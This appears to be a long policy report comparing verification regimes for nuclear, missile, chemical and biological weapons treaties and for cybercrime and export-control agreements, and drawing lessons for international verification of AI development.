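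Correctness checks had some value even in Iraq. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to take safeguarded uranium from a reactor for a bomb, but it never carried out the plan. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. States that wanted a bomb usually built separate, secret facilities. This suggests that safeguards at declared sites deterred diversion, or at least made secret facilities more attractive.

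### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA first made fuller use of the powers it already had, for example by asking for design information earlier and by taking environmental samples at declared sites. Wider powers needed the consent of each state. In 1997 the agency's board approved a template for an Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. It widened inspection in three main ways:

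- **Declarations:** The state also reports on uranium mines and mills, all the buildings on a nuclear site, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges.
- **Access:** Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also ask to visit other locations to resolve a question.
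- **Environmental samples:** Inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory. Enriching uranium scatters microscopic particles, and their isotopes can indicate what a plant has been doing.

Inspectors still do not have the right to go wherever they want at any time. Outside the declared places, they must usually begin by taking environmental samples. If these don't settle the question, they can look around and measure radiation. A state that cannot let them into a location can offer access to a neighbouring one or propose another way to resolve the question.

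With both agreements in force, the IAEA can eventually reach its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. To do so, it must find no sign of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities elsewhere. States then receive fewer routine inspections, because diverting used fuel is much less useful to a country with no secret plant to extract the plutonium. By June 2026 the agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union. Baker reports 60 unfinished evaluations for 2021, so the backlog has hardly changed. Other states have not accepted the protocol, and most governments do not think the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires it.

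The protocol did not give the IAEA an intelligence service. Baker looked at the four countries where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities: Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Syria. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the war. Its ordinary procedures did not start the investigation in any of the four. An accusation by one government against a rival carries limited weight, but inspectors can investigate it and find evidence that others will accept. At three suspected sites in Iran, for example, samples contained particles of processed uranium that the government struggled to explain.

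Baker finds no known major failure in states with an Additional Protocol but calls the protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. A government that plans to build a secret plant has good reason not to accept the protocol, so this record may partly reflect which states joined. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while they had only comprehensive agreements, and safeguards did not alert the agency to them. The protocol was clearly an improvement, but nobody can say how likely it is to catch a determined government that has accepted it.

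### Verification between two rivals

The missiles that American and Soviet inspectors checked under START I were easier to verify than plutonium because they were large and countable. A few extra missiles among thousands would also have changed little, whereas 8 kg of plutonium could be a country's first bomb. Protecting secrets was harder, because each side let the other's officers into its missile bases. The Soviet Union had refused inspections in the 1972 agreements because it feared espionage.

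The INF Treaty of 1987, START I of 1991 and New START of 2010 used much the same routine. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, with their locations and dimensions, and kept it up to date. Each side then received a fixed number of inspections, between 10 and 28 a year depending on the treaty. According to Baker, the detail mattered because a rival can disprove the number reported for a single base by visiting it, but must know about most of a country's bases to disprove a national total.

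Inspectors mostly counted missiles and measured them with simple tools. They visited only declared sites and left the search for hidden missiles to satellites and other national technical means. To make this remote monitoring easier, the treaties banned interference with it, such as jamming satellites or hiding mobile missiles under nets, and required the parties to display some weapons in the open. START I also required different types of missile to have visible distinguishing features and banned most encryption of the data that missiles transmit during test flights.

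The monitors lived beside the missile factories but never entered them. A fence with sensors or cameras surrounded each plant, and anything large enough to contain a banned missile had to leave through a few monitored exits. There the monitors measured or weighed it and, when necessary, X-rayed it. The two countries set up such systems at three plants. New START dropped them, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful.

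The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. The two missiles looked alike from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Three warheads produce a different pattern from one, so inspectors could identify the missile without opening it. A simple neutron count also reveals far less about a warhead's design than a picture of its interior would. New START solved a similar problem with simpler equipment. The host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, and inspectors counted the bumps.

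These three treaties led to only one accusation of serious secret cheating. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, about five years after Russia began developing it. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the Americans relied on their own intelligence. Baker tentatively judges this monitoring adequate, partly because American officials said in 2019 that Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. However, most of the evidence comes from the United States. Neither country seems to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed, so the inspections were never tested against the most serious kind of cheating.

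### Cost, intrusion and time

The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, covering 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent over 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023, which works out at just under five days per verification. The time required varies widely, and a full stocktaking at one large plant can occupy up to ten inspectors for one or two weeks.

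Baker puts the agency's 2022 verification budget at about $150 million, or roughly $50,000 for each field verification, including analysis at headquarters. For comparison, the organisation that monitors the world for nuclear tests spent about $100 million on verification in 2020. Its network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known tests, although the treaty it was built for, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, has never entered into force.

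Plants lose money when they stop for an inspection. Baker assumes that each plant loses two days of production a year and estimates the total cost at about 0.002% of the world's economic output. This estimate is rough, but two days would have to be a very large underestimate before the cost became a serious objection. However, the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload and strained budgets at the agency. The agency pays for inspections from its regular budget but increasingly depends on voluntary contributions to develop new methods.

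Governments have generally worried more about intrusion. Japan, which had advanced industries to protect, pressed for especially strict confidentiality rules in the negotiations on the 1970s template. Other countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage, and the nuclear-weapon states eased this fear by offering to accept safeguards on their own civil plants. Inspections came with many precautions, such as escorts, checks on inspectors' equipment and cameras that do not transmit live pictures. According to an IAEA history from 1998, there had been no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. The agency was reporting on itself, but companies and governments with valuable secrets would have had strong reason to complain about any leak.

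Strong verification took decades to develop. The IAEA's first safeguards system covered only research and experimental reactors. The agency extended it to other kinds of nuclear facility during the 1960s, and the Additional Protocol came forty years after the agency began work. At first, governments would have considered unannounced inspections an unacceptable violation of sovereignty. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise relied on satellites alone at first, then accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles, and later of long-range ones. In Baker's account, each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one, and new powers spread much faster when the IAEA could adopt them by a vote than when every state had to ratify them.

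Baker, who did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, recommends starting AI verification with a limited system whose powers are easy to extend. Developers would also need ways to inspect chips that protect the owners' data. Baker thinks that if these conditions are met, the main foreseeable obstacles would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame, at least for AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. The comparison is weakest where nuclear inspectors relied on physics. Training a dangerous model leaves no trace comparable to the uranium particles around an enrichment plant, and Fujimoto and Benz note that AI does not yet have measurements that experts on both sides can check against an objective standard.

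## Why do chemical weapons have inspectors when biological weapons do not?

For much of the twentieth century, diplomats treated poison gas and germ weapons as one problem. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war but let countries keep making and storing them. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, as the easier half of the problem. Governments eventually agreed on two treaties with very similar prohibitions. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out inspections. Comparing the two is about as close to a natural experiment as arms control offers, but the Cold War ended between the treaties, and that may also explain why they differ.

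### A ban on purposes

Article I of the BWC forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Analysts call this a general purpose criterion because it bans all such agents and toxins unless they are held for a permitted purpose and in a suitable amount. Richard Guthrie's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) explains that the ban therefore covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. The drawback is that an inspector who finds a freezer of anthrax bacteria may not be able to tell whether it belongs to a vaccine laboratory, where it is legal, or a weapons laboratory, where it is not.

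The negotiators left inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention mainly because the Soviet Union would not accept them, and the United States did not insist. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers doubted their military value, so his government thought it was giving up little. A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI.

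The BWC has 189 members but no organisation of its own. A support unit, which began work in 2007 with three staff, helps members with meetings and paperwork. Figures in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) imply a yearly budget of about $2 million for the whole convention. The OPCW spends around forty times as much.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union helped draft the BWC and signed it in 1972. A year later it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian producer of drugs and vaccines and did make some. Its main task, under military direction, was to develop biological weapons. Leading Soviet biologists had argued that genetic engineering would make such weapons much more useful, and many officials assumed that the Americans had secretly kept their own programme.

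Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said it employed more than 30,000 people at about forty sites. Scientists at Obolensk, near Moscow, bred antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and the Vector institute in Siberia worked on viruses, including smallpox. By Alibek's account, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within ten months of an order to mobilise. The plant did not need to keep a large stock in peacetime, so an inspector would have found little anthrax agent to count.

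In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow in 1980, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no right to inspect the site, and the Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the Security Council. Some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. In 1992, President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Researchers then mapped where the victims had been and found that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

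The larger programme became known through people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments confronted the Soviet leadership privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the sites. The experts saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols, which seemed excessive for the vaccine work their hosts described, and a scientist at Vector mentioned research on smallpox. They left convinced that the programme was offensive, but their hosts had offered an innocent explanation for nearly everything, and they could not have proved it to a sceptic.

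Soviet experts toured American sites that December. Alibek, who was among them, wrote later that he saw no sign of a weapons programme, although his superiors wanted a report of one. He emigrated to the United States in 1992 and gave a much fuller account than Pasechnik had. That year Russia acknowledged an offensive programme that had lasted until March 1992 and agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States. It never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. The United States still accuses Russia of having a biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

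The BWC failed to detect Biopreparat, as Wasil and colleagues point out, but it had no means of detecting violations. Its unverified promise did not restrain a government that wanted the weapons and did not expect to be caught.

The promise not to build biological weapons may have worked better elsewhere. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, gives another reason, that such weapons are easy to make but hard to use and can infect the attacker. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a government that sees little use in a weapon can easily keep a promise not to build it.

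### Voluntary reports

After Sverdlovsk, the members looked for ways to make the convention more credible. In 1986 they agreed to exchange yearly reports as a confidence-building measure, and in 1991 they expanded the reports to cover more subjects. These include high-security laboratories, biodefence research, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes.

Participation was poor for decades. According to *BWC confidence building measures*, no more than half of the members submitted a report in any year until 2021. Participation has since improved, with CBW Events (2025) recording 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024. The 2025 total had reached 117 by 9 December, or 62% of the members. Members disagree about whether reporting is mandatory. At a meeting in 2025, Bhutan's delegate suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of resources, not of political will.

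Higher participation doesn't make the reports evidence of compliance, because nobody is responsible for analysing them or checking their accuracy. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that of the 113 members that submitted reports, 74 kept them restricted, so the public can read reports from only about a fifth of the convention's members. A UN transcript of a 2025 meeting records that members last changed the forms in 2011, and only slightly.

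### The failed protocol

In 1991 the members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. The group reported in September 1993 on 21 on-site and off-site measures. It concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some, especially in combination, could strengthen the convention. According to CBW Events, the members have not examined the science of verification thoroughly since.

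A body called the Ad Hoc Group then negotiated a binding protocol from 1995 to 2001. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 200 pages. States would have declared their main biodefence sites, their highest-security laboratories, and many vaccine plants and other production sites. A new organisation would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites, mainly to encourage accurate declarations. A member could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation, but a council of member states would have had to approve any investigation of a facility.

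In July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no amendment could save it. The US government gave three main reasons:

- **Detection:** The protocol would not make it much easier to catch a cheat, because an illegal programme could hide in an undeclared building or look like legitimate work.
- **Secrets:** Visits would put companies' confidential information and American biodefence research at risk.
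- **Export controls:** Some countries wanted to use the protocol to weaken restrictions on selling them biological equipment.

Supporters replied that the United States had pressed for weaker declarations and visits during the talks and was now objecting to the result. Several delegations wanted to continue without the Americans, but the group worked by consensus, so the negotiations stopped. At the end of 2001, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year.

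### The Working Group and the AI proposal

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the members set up a Working Group on strengthening the convention. Progress has been slow. At its session in December 2025, the group read a 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph and reached page 21 in five days. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text. The group's last session is due on 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference in 2027 would then have to adopt the results.

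Even if members adopted the draft, the convention would still have no inspectors. The draft proposes another working group on compliance and verification, which could meet for 20 days a year at an estimated cost of about $600,000, nearly a third of the convention's present annual budget. It also proposes two standing mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for technical assistance. CBW Events estimates that a permanent institution would be at least a decade away even if members began negotiating one now.

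Most delegations support the package. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections in recent sessions, and Russian objections about the role of observers reduced the annual meeting of members to a formality in 2023, 2024 and 2025. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another old dispute, over trade. Some members want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep their right to refuse sales.

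On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". This was a surprise because the United States had opposed a verification system for more than two decades. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged the convention's members to use the political opening and not dwell on the details of the proposal. The United States (2025) repeated the offer in October, this time describing a "suite" of tools, and American officials held a lunchtime event about it in Geneva in December (*Modern Tools for Modern Threats*, 2025).

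The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) is a critical account of that event. The United States had submitted no working paper. Its officials suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and monitor supply chains. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno gave the main speech, which did not mention verification until the last paragraph and did not connect it with AI.

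AI could still be of some use. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests a voluntary one-year trial in which software would compare members' reports with patents, budgets and scientific papers in many languages. If an active laboratory suddenly stopped publishing, for example, the software would flag it for an analyst, who would decide whether to ask about it. But if the software used only public reports, it would scrutinise the most open countries most closely. Members would also have to trust a system whose reasoning they may not be able to follow, and the software could not give inspectors access to a building that a government keeps closed.

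The American proposal leaves unclear what kind of verification the United States would accept. In February 2026 the US delegation wanted the new group to consider verifying compliance with only Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy existing ones. In August it raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

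The CWC also defines banned weapons by their purpose. It covers any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose and in a type and amount that suit that purpose. The negotiators added three lists, called schedules, to guide inspectors. A newly invented nerve agent is illegal as a weapon even if it isn't on any schedule.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules sort chemicals by how useful they are in weapons and in ordinary industry. States declare plants that handle more than a certain amount a year, and the larger plants are open to routine inspection.

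| Category | Example | Ordinary use | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none | 100 g | All declared production sites |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a weapon in the First World War | Plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Very wide | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

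A state may have at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. For the other categories, inspectors mainly check that a plant's activities match its declaration and that the plant isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals. They look at equipment and records and can take samples. The OPCW's portable analysers can run in a restricted mode that reports only matches with chemicals relevant to the convention, so inspectors do not learn what else is in a company's product.

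The OPCW carries out around 240 industry inspections in a normal year, and about 5,000 plants are open to inspection. Plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals are inspected more often than average, while a low-risk plant may go many years without a visit. These inspections have uncovered errors in declarations but, as far as outsiders know, no secret weapons programme. They may deter governments from using declared plants for weapons, as nuclear safeguards seem to do, or few governments may have wanted to.

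The convention provides challenge inspections for suspicions about any other place. A member can request one anywhere on another member's territory, and the inspected state cannot refuse and may get only 12 hours' notice. The OPCW's council of 41 states can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the scope of the convention. Under rules called "managed access", the inspected state may cover equipment, lock away papers and limit which rooms inspectors enter, but it must then try to address the suspicion in some other way.

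No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, although several have accused others of violations. A member that requested one would have to reveal some of its evidence, would risk embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing, and might provoke a request against itself. The power to request an inspection may still deter cheating, but the longer members go without using it, the more hostile the first request will look.

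The OPCW's clearest success is the destruction of declared stockpiles. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, more than nine-tenths of it in Russia and the United States. Inspectors watched the destruction, and the United States destroyed its last munition in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. This success covers only what governments declared. Syria, for example, joined the treaty in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons.

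### Living material and shared equipment

The most common explanation is that living organisms reproduce and die, so inspectors could not reliably compare what goes into a plant with what comes out, as nuclear and chemical inspectors do. Suppose a laboratory has one milligram of bacteria that double every half hour. After 20 doublings, or ten hours, it could in principle have about a kilogram, given enough nutrients. Even a missing milligram could matter, but weighing the stocks of a working laboratory would not reveal the loss. Inspectors would therefore have no threshold quantity like the 8 kg the IAEA uses for plutonium.

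This rules out one method of verification, but not all of them. A country that wants an arsenal also has to grow, dry, store and test its agents, and it has to buy supplies that don't multiply. In late 1994 and early 1995, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, while its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. About 17 tonnes were missing. Faced with this evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. After a senior official defected, it also admitted putting them into weapons. The inspectors had far wider powers than any treaty gives, but they caught the programme partly by accounting for supplies.

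Toxins are another exception. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, comes from a living thing but does not reproduce, and it falls under both conventions. The CWC lists it in Schedule 1, with production limits and inspections, while the BWC bans it as a weapon but sets up no checks.

A second explanation is that the same biological equipment can serve medicine, food and weapons, although chemical plants are dual-use too. Lewis recalls that officials once considered restrictions on breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological agents. In the late 1990s a Pentagon agency built a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial parts and ran it with harmless bacteria, to learn how easily somebody could do the same unnoticed. Similarly, a chemical factory that makes pesticides in batches can switch to another product, and phosgene is both an industrial chemical and a weapon.

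The equipment needed for chemical and biological weapons differs only in degree, but the difference is large. A biological weapons plant can be smaller than a chemical one, and its operators can sterilise it quickly. Negotiators of the chemical treaty could also exempt small quantities of most chemicals from monitoring without weakening it much, because armies need tonnes of chemical agents.

### Two industries

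Chemical companies also had trade secrets, so secrecy alone cannot explain why only the chemical treaty has inspectors. The industry's attitude to the negotiations made a considerable difference. In the 1980s Iraq used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens, and reporters traced some of the ingredients and equipment to Western firms. Large chemical companies wanted to separate their business from weapons, and they expected to be regulated anyway. Their trade associations advised the negotiators on definitions and thresholds, and industry representatives from many countries backed a ban at a conference in Canberra in 1989. Companies also opened plants for trial inspections, which helped negotiators learn which rules protected confidential information and which disrupted production.

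The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. The American chemical industry's main association warned that the industry could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate did so in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

American drug and biotechnology companies were much less helpful to the Ad Hoc Group. Their main association, PhRMA, accepted investigations of serious suspicions but opposed routine visits. It had some reason to worry. A sample from a chemical plant may reveal a formula, but a few cells of a production strain could allow a rival to grow the strain itself. A rumour that inspectors were looking for germ weapons could also damage a medicine's reputation. The companies had little to gain from supporting the protocol, because few people linked them with weapons and the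 draft did not threaten their exports as the CWC had threatened chemical exports.

National regulators already routinely inspected drug factories and their production records. Companies trusted these regulators because domestic law protected the information and the regulators had no ties to foreign competitors. An international body could have adopted similar protections, such as using tests that respond only to listed pathogens or banning inspectors from removing living samples. These would have reduced the risk to trade secrets but also made the inspections less informative.

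The chemical industry could not have brought about inspections on its own. The United States proposed very intrusive inspections in 1984, when most observers expected the Soviet Union to refuse, but the Soviet government accepted the principle in 1987. Both countries had huge stockpiles to destroy, and each wanted to see the other do it. The end of the Cold War wasn't sufficient either, because the Ad Hoc Group's talks on biological weapons took place in an even friendlier period and still failed. By then the US government wanted to protect its secret biodefence work and doubted that visits would reveal much about other countries. Biology makes strong verification difficult, but these political choices seem to be the bigger reason that not even a weak system exists.

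### Would partial inspections have helped?

Supporters of partial inspections can point to the scale of Biopreparat. Its civilian cover worked partly because no outsider had a right to inspect its sites. If the Soviet Union had been required to declare its large fermenters and high-security laboratories, it would have had to either build them in secret or invent a peaceful purpose for each, keep consistent records and coach thousands of employees. The experts who visited in 1991 noticed within days that the equipment did not fit the explanations. Regular visits also give honest governments a reason to keep their declarations accurate.

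Opponents of inspections can cite some of the same history. The Soviet hosts had an explanation for every suspicious room, and a less expert or more cautious team might have believed them. UN inspectors visited Al-Hakam, Iraq's main anthrax plant, for several years while the government presented it as an animal feed factory. A cheating government could cite such visits as proof of its innocence, and the burden of inspection would fall mostly on honest companies and laboratories.

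The false assurance an inspection gives depends on how people interpret the result. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a secret programme, and inspectors would have a 20% chance of finding such a programme. If they find nothing, the government should lower its estimate only to about 8%. If they would have had an 80% chance of finding it, the estimate should fall to about 2%. A weak inspection therefore justifies very little extra confidence, but officials may treat it as a strong one. An inspectorate can reduce this danger by reporting what it checked and how likely it was to notice a violation, rather than declaring a country compliant, though its member states may prefer the simpler verdict.

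A modest inspection system would probably have made a biological weapons programme on the Soviet scale slower and riskier, but it would have done little to stop a few people in a small laboratory. It was hardly an option in 1972, because demanding inspections would probably have kept the Soviet Union out of the treaty. The protocol made it an option in 2001, when the case for rejecting it was weaker. Critics were right that the protocol could not verify compliance with much confidence, but the treaty's members have had no inspections since, and the United States did not offer its own verification plan until 2025.

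## What have agreements on digital technology achieved?

In agreements on digital technology, governments have settled which acts to prosecute, which sales to license and how they themselves should behave. No major agreement sends inspectors to look for malicious software, which a computer can copy in less than a second, whereas a laboratory needs hours to grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a milligram.

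### The Budapest Convention

In May 2000 a computer worm called ILOVEYOU spread by email from the Philippines to millions of computers. Investigators soon found a suspect, but prosecutors dropped the case because Philippine law did not yet ban what he had done. Other countries could not easily have tried him either, because states usually extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both countries.

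The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that later sponsored a treaty on AI, adopted the Budapest Convention on cybercrime in November 2001, and it entered into force in 2004. According to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*, each party must write a common list of crimes into its own law. The list includes breaking into computers, damaging data, computer fraud and child sexual abuse material.

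The parties also help one another collect evidence. If police in Portugal trace a fraud to a server in Japan, the company running the server may delete its records within weeks, so the Portuguese police call a contact point that Japan has to staff day and night. Japan can then order the company to keep the data for at least 60 days while Portugal prepares a formal request. Japanese authorities check the request against their own law, obtain the data and send it. This often takes months. A newer protocol would let police ask a foreign company directly for the name and address behind an account.

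The convention had 82 parties in June 2026, and 13 more states had been invited to join, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). By contrast, only four of the 52 states that have signed the evidence protocol have ratified it, and it needs five ratifications to enter into force.

The convention's clearest achievement is making countries' criminal laws more compatible, because a country has to bring its own laws into line to join. Its effect on crime is much harder to judge. Russia never joined, partly because it objected to a clause that sometimes lets police read data stored in another country without asking that country's government. Many ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, work from Russia. At a UN meeting in July 2026, the EU, Germany and Thailand were among those calling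 ransomware the most acute threat, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia wanted a global treaty instead and started the process that led to the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. In October 2025, 72 states signed it in Hanoi. Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that the number had risen to 96 by early December 2026. The signatories include China, Russia, Britain, Canada and two-thirds of the EU's members, but not the United States. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the convention. It enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, so it does not bind anyone yet.

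The UN Convention against Cybercrime has procedures for sharing evidence that resemble those of the Budapest Convention. A party can ask for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups and technology companies object that each country sets its own sentences. A government that punishes insults to its president with five years in prison could ask another country for a critic's private messages. The convention also lets governments order companies to keep such requests secret.

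Defenders point to safeguards in the text. It rules out any interpretation that would permit the suppression of human rights, and a state may refuse a request that seems intended to punish someone for their political opinions or that concerns an act that is not a crime under its own law. The four-year minimum is stricter than the Budapest Convention, under which parties can seek electronic evidence of any crime. The final text is narrower than Russia wanted. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026) notes that Russia had also asked for provisions on "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but got a treaty on hacking and fraud. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime thinks that many signatories see opportunities for cooperation in it.

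The safeguards only work if the country receiving the request wants to refuse. They would do little for a dissident whose messages are stored in a country friendly to the government asking for them. The Budapest Convention reduces this risk because outside countries can join only by invitation, although its parties include Rwanda and Cameroon.

The three ratifications also show how much a state can opt out of. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records that all three states rejected the clause allowing disputes to go to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, online grooming and sharing intimate images without consent, saying they contradict Islamic law and its legislation and values. Azerbaijan used an option to punish unauthorised access only under certain conditions, such as dishonest intent.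 This could protect researchers who break into systems to find flaws, but the convention makes this protection optional.

Governments are discussing a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, and a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate one. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) compares the proposals. Russia wants to add extremism, public disorder and a catch-all offence for other harmful acts committed with computers. China's proposed offences include deliberately spreading false information with AI. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone creates new offences. They have a good case, at least on AI, because the convention defines crimes without naming particular technologies and so already covers fraud committed with an AI model.

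### The 2013 rule on intrusion software

Export controls apply before anyone commits a crime. Through the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states coordinate their controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. It is not a treaty, and members cannot veto one another's sales. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists China, Israel and Belarus as notable non-members.

During the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists discovered that governments in the region were using Western surveillance software against them. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to add such products to its control list. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) explains that the members defined "intrusion software" as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that either extracts data or makes a program carry out instructions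 from outside. They controlled the products that create, deliver or operate this software, and the "technology" for developing it, but not the software itself.

People who defend computers do many of the same things as people who attack them. Suppose a researcher in Berlin finds a flaw in a phone made by an American company. To convince the company, she writes a short program that exploits the flaw, and she explains how it works. Her explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, and sending it to the United States would be an export. She might have to wait for a licence while criminals are already using the flaw. Security companies also complained that the definition covered some of their own products, which modify running programs to protect them. Just Security warned early on that the wording might apply to software that installs updates automatically.

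The US Commerce Department made the problem worse when it proposed its own version in 2015. The proposal had no exception for security research and could have required a licence to show an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to a foreign colleague. Security companies and human rights groups objected, although activists had originally called for controls on surveillance software. The department withdrew the proposal. The United States tried to change the Wassenaar text in December 2016, but the other members did not agree.

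They did agree a year later, after American negotiators tried again. The 2017 amendments limited part of the rule to software designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, which means directing it once it is running. The amendments also exempted updates authorised by a system's owner and technology that people share to report a flaw or respond to an attack. The exemption for shared technology would cover the researcher in Berlin.

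The United States put the amended rule into effect in 2022, nine years after the original decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) uses 34 questions and answers to explain it. The rule does not cover published software or exploits themselves, and companies can sell the controlled products to most banks and hospitals without a licence. They generally need a licence to sell to the governments of certain listed countries. They also lose the exemption if they have reason to know that someone will use the product to break into a system without the owner's permission. Restricting sales by buyer and purpose fits the original aim better than a purely technical definition, for the same reason that the chemical and biological weapons treaties define weapons by their purpose.

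The controls, which require export licences but do not ban sales, do not seem to have stopped the spyware trade. Hinck notes that the EU set out to revise its export law as revelations continued about European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators. Israel copies the Wassenaar lists into its own law, but it approved exports of Pegasus, a program that governments have used to spy on journalists and activists. Governments at the July 2026 UN meeting were still worried about the spread of such tools. The controls did give governments the power to refuse a sale, and the trade might have grown faster without licensing.

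### Russia's vetoes

The Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so a single government can block any change to the list. Russia has often done so since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that members still updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, but SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* says that a Russian veto blocked several additions that year. Wasil and colleagues list Russia's vetoes as a case of non-compliance, although the consensus rule permits them.

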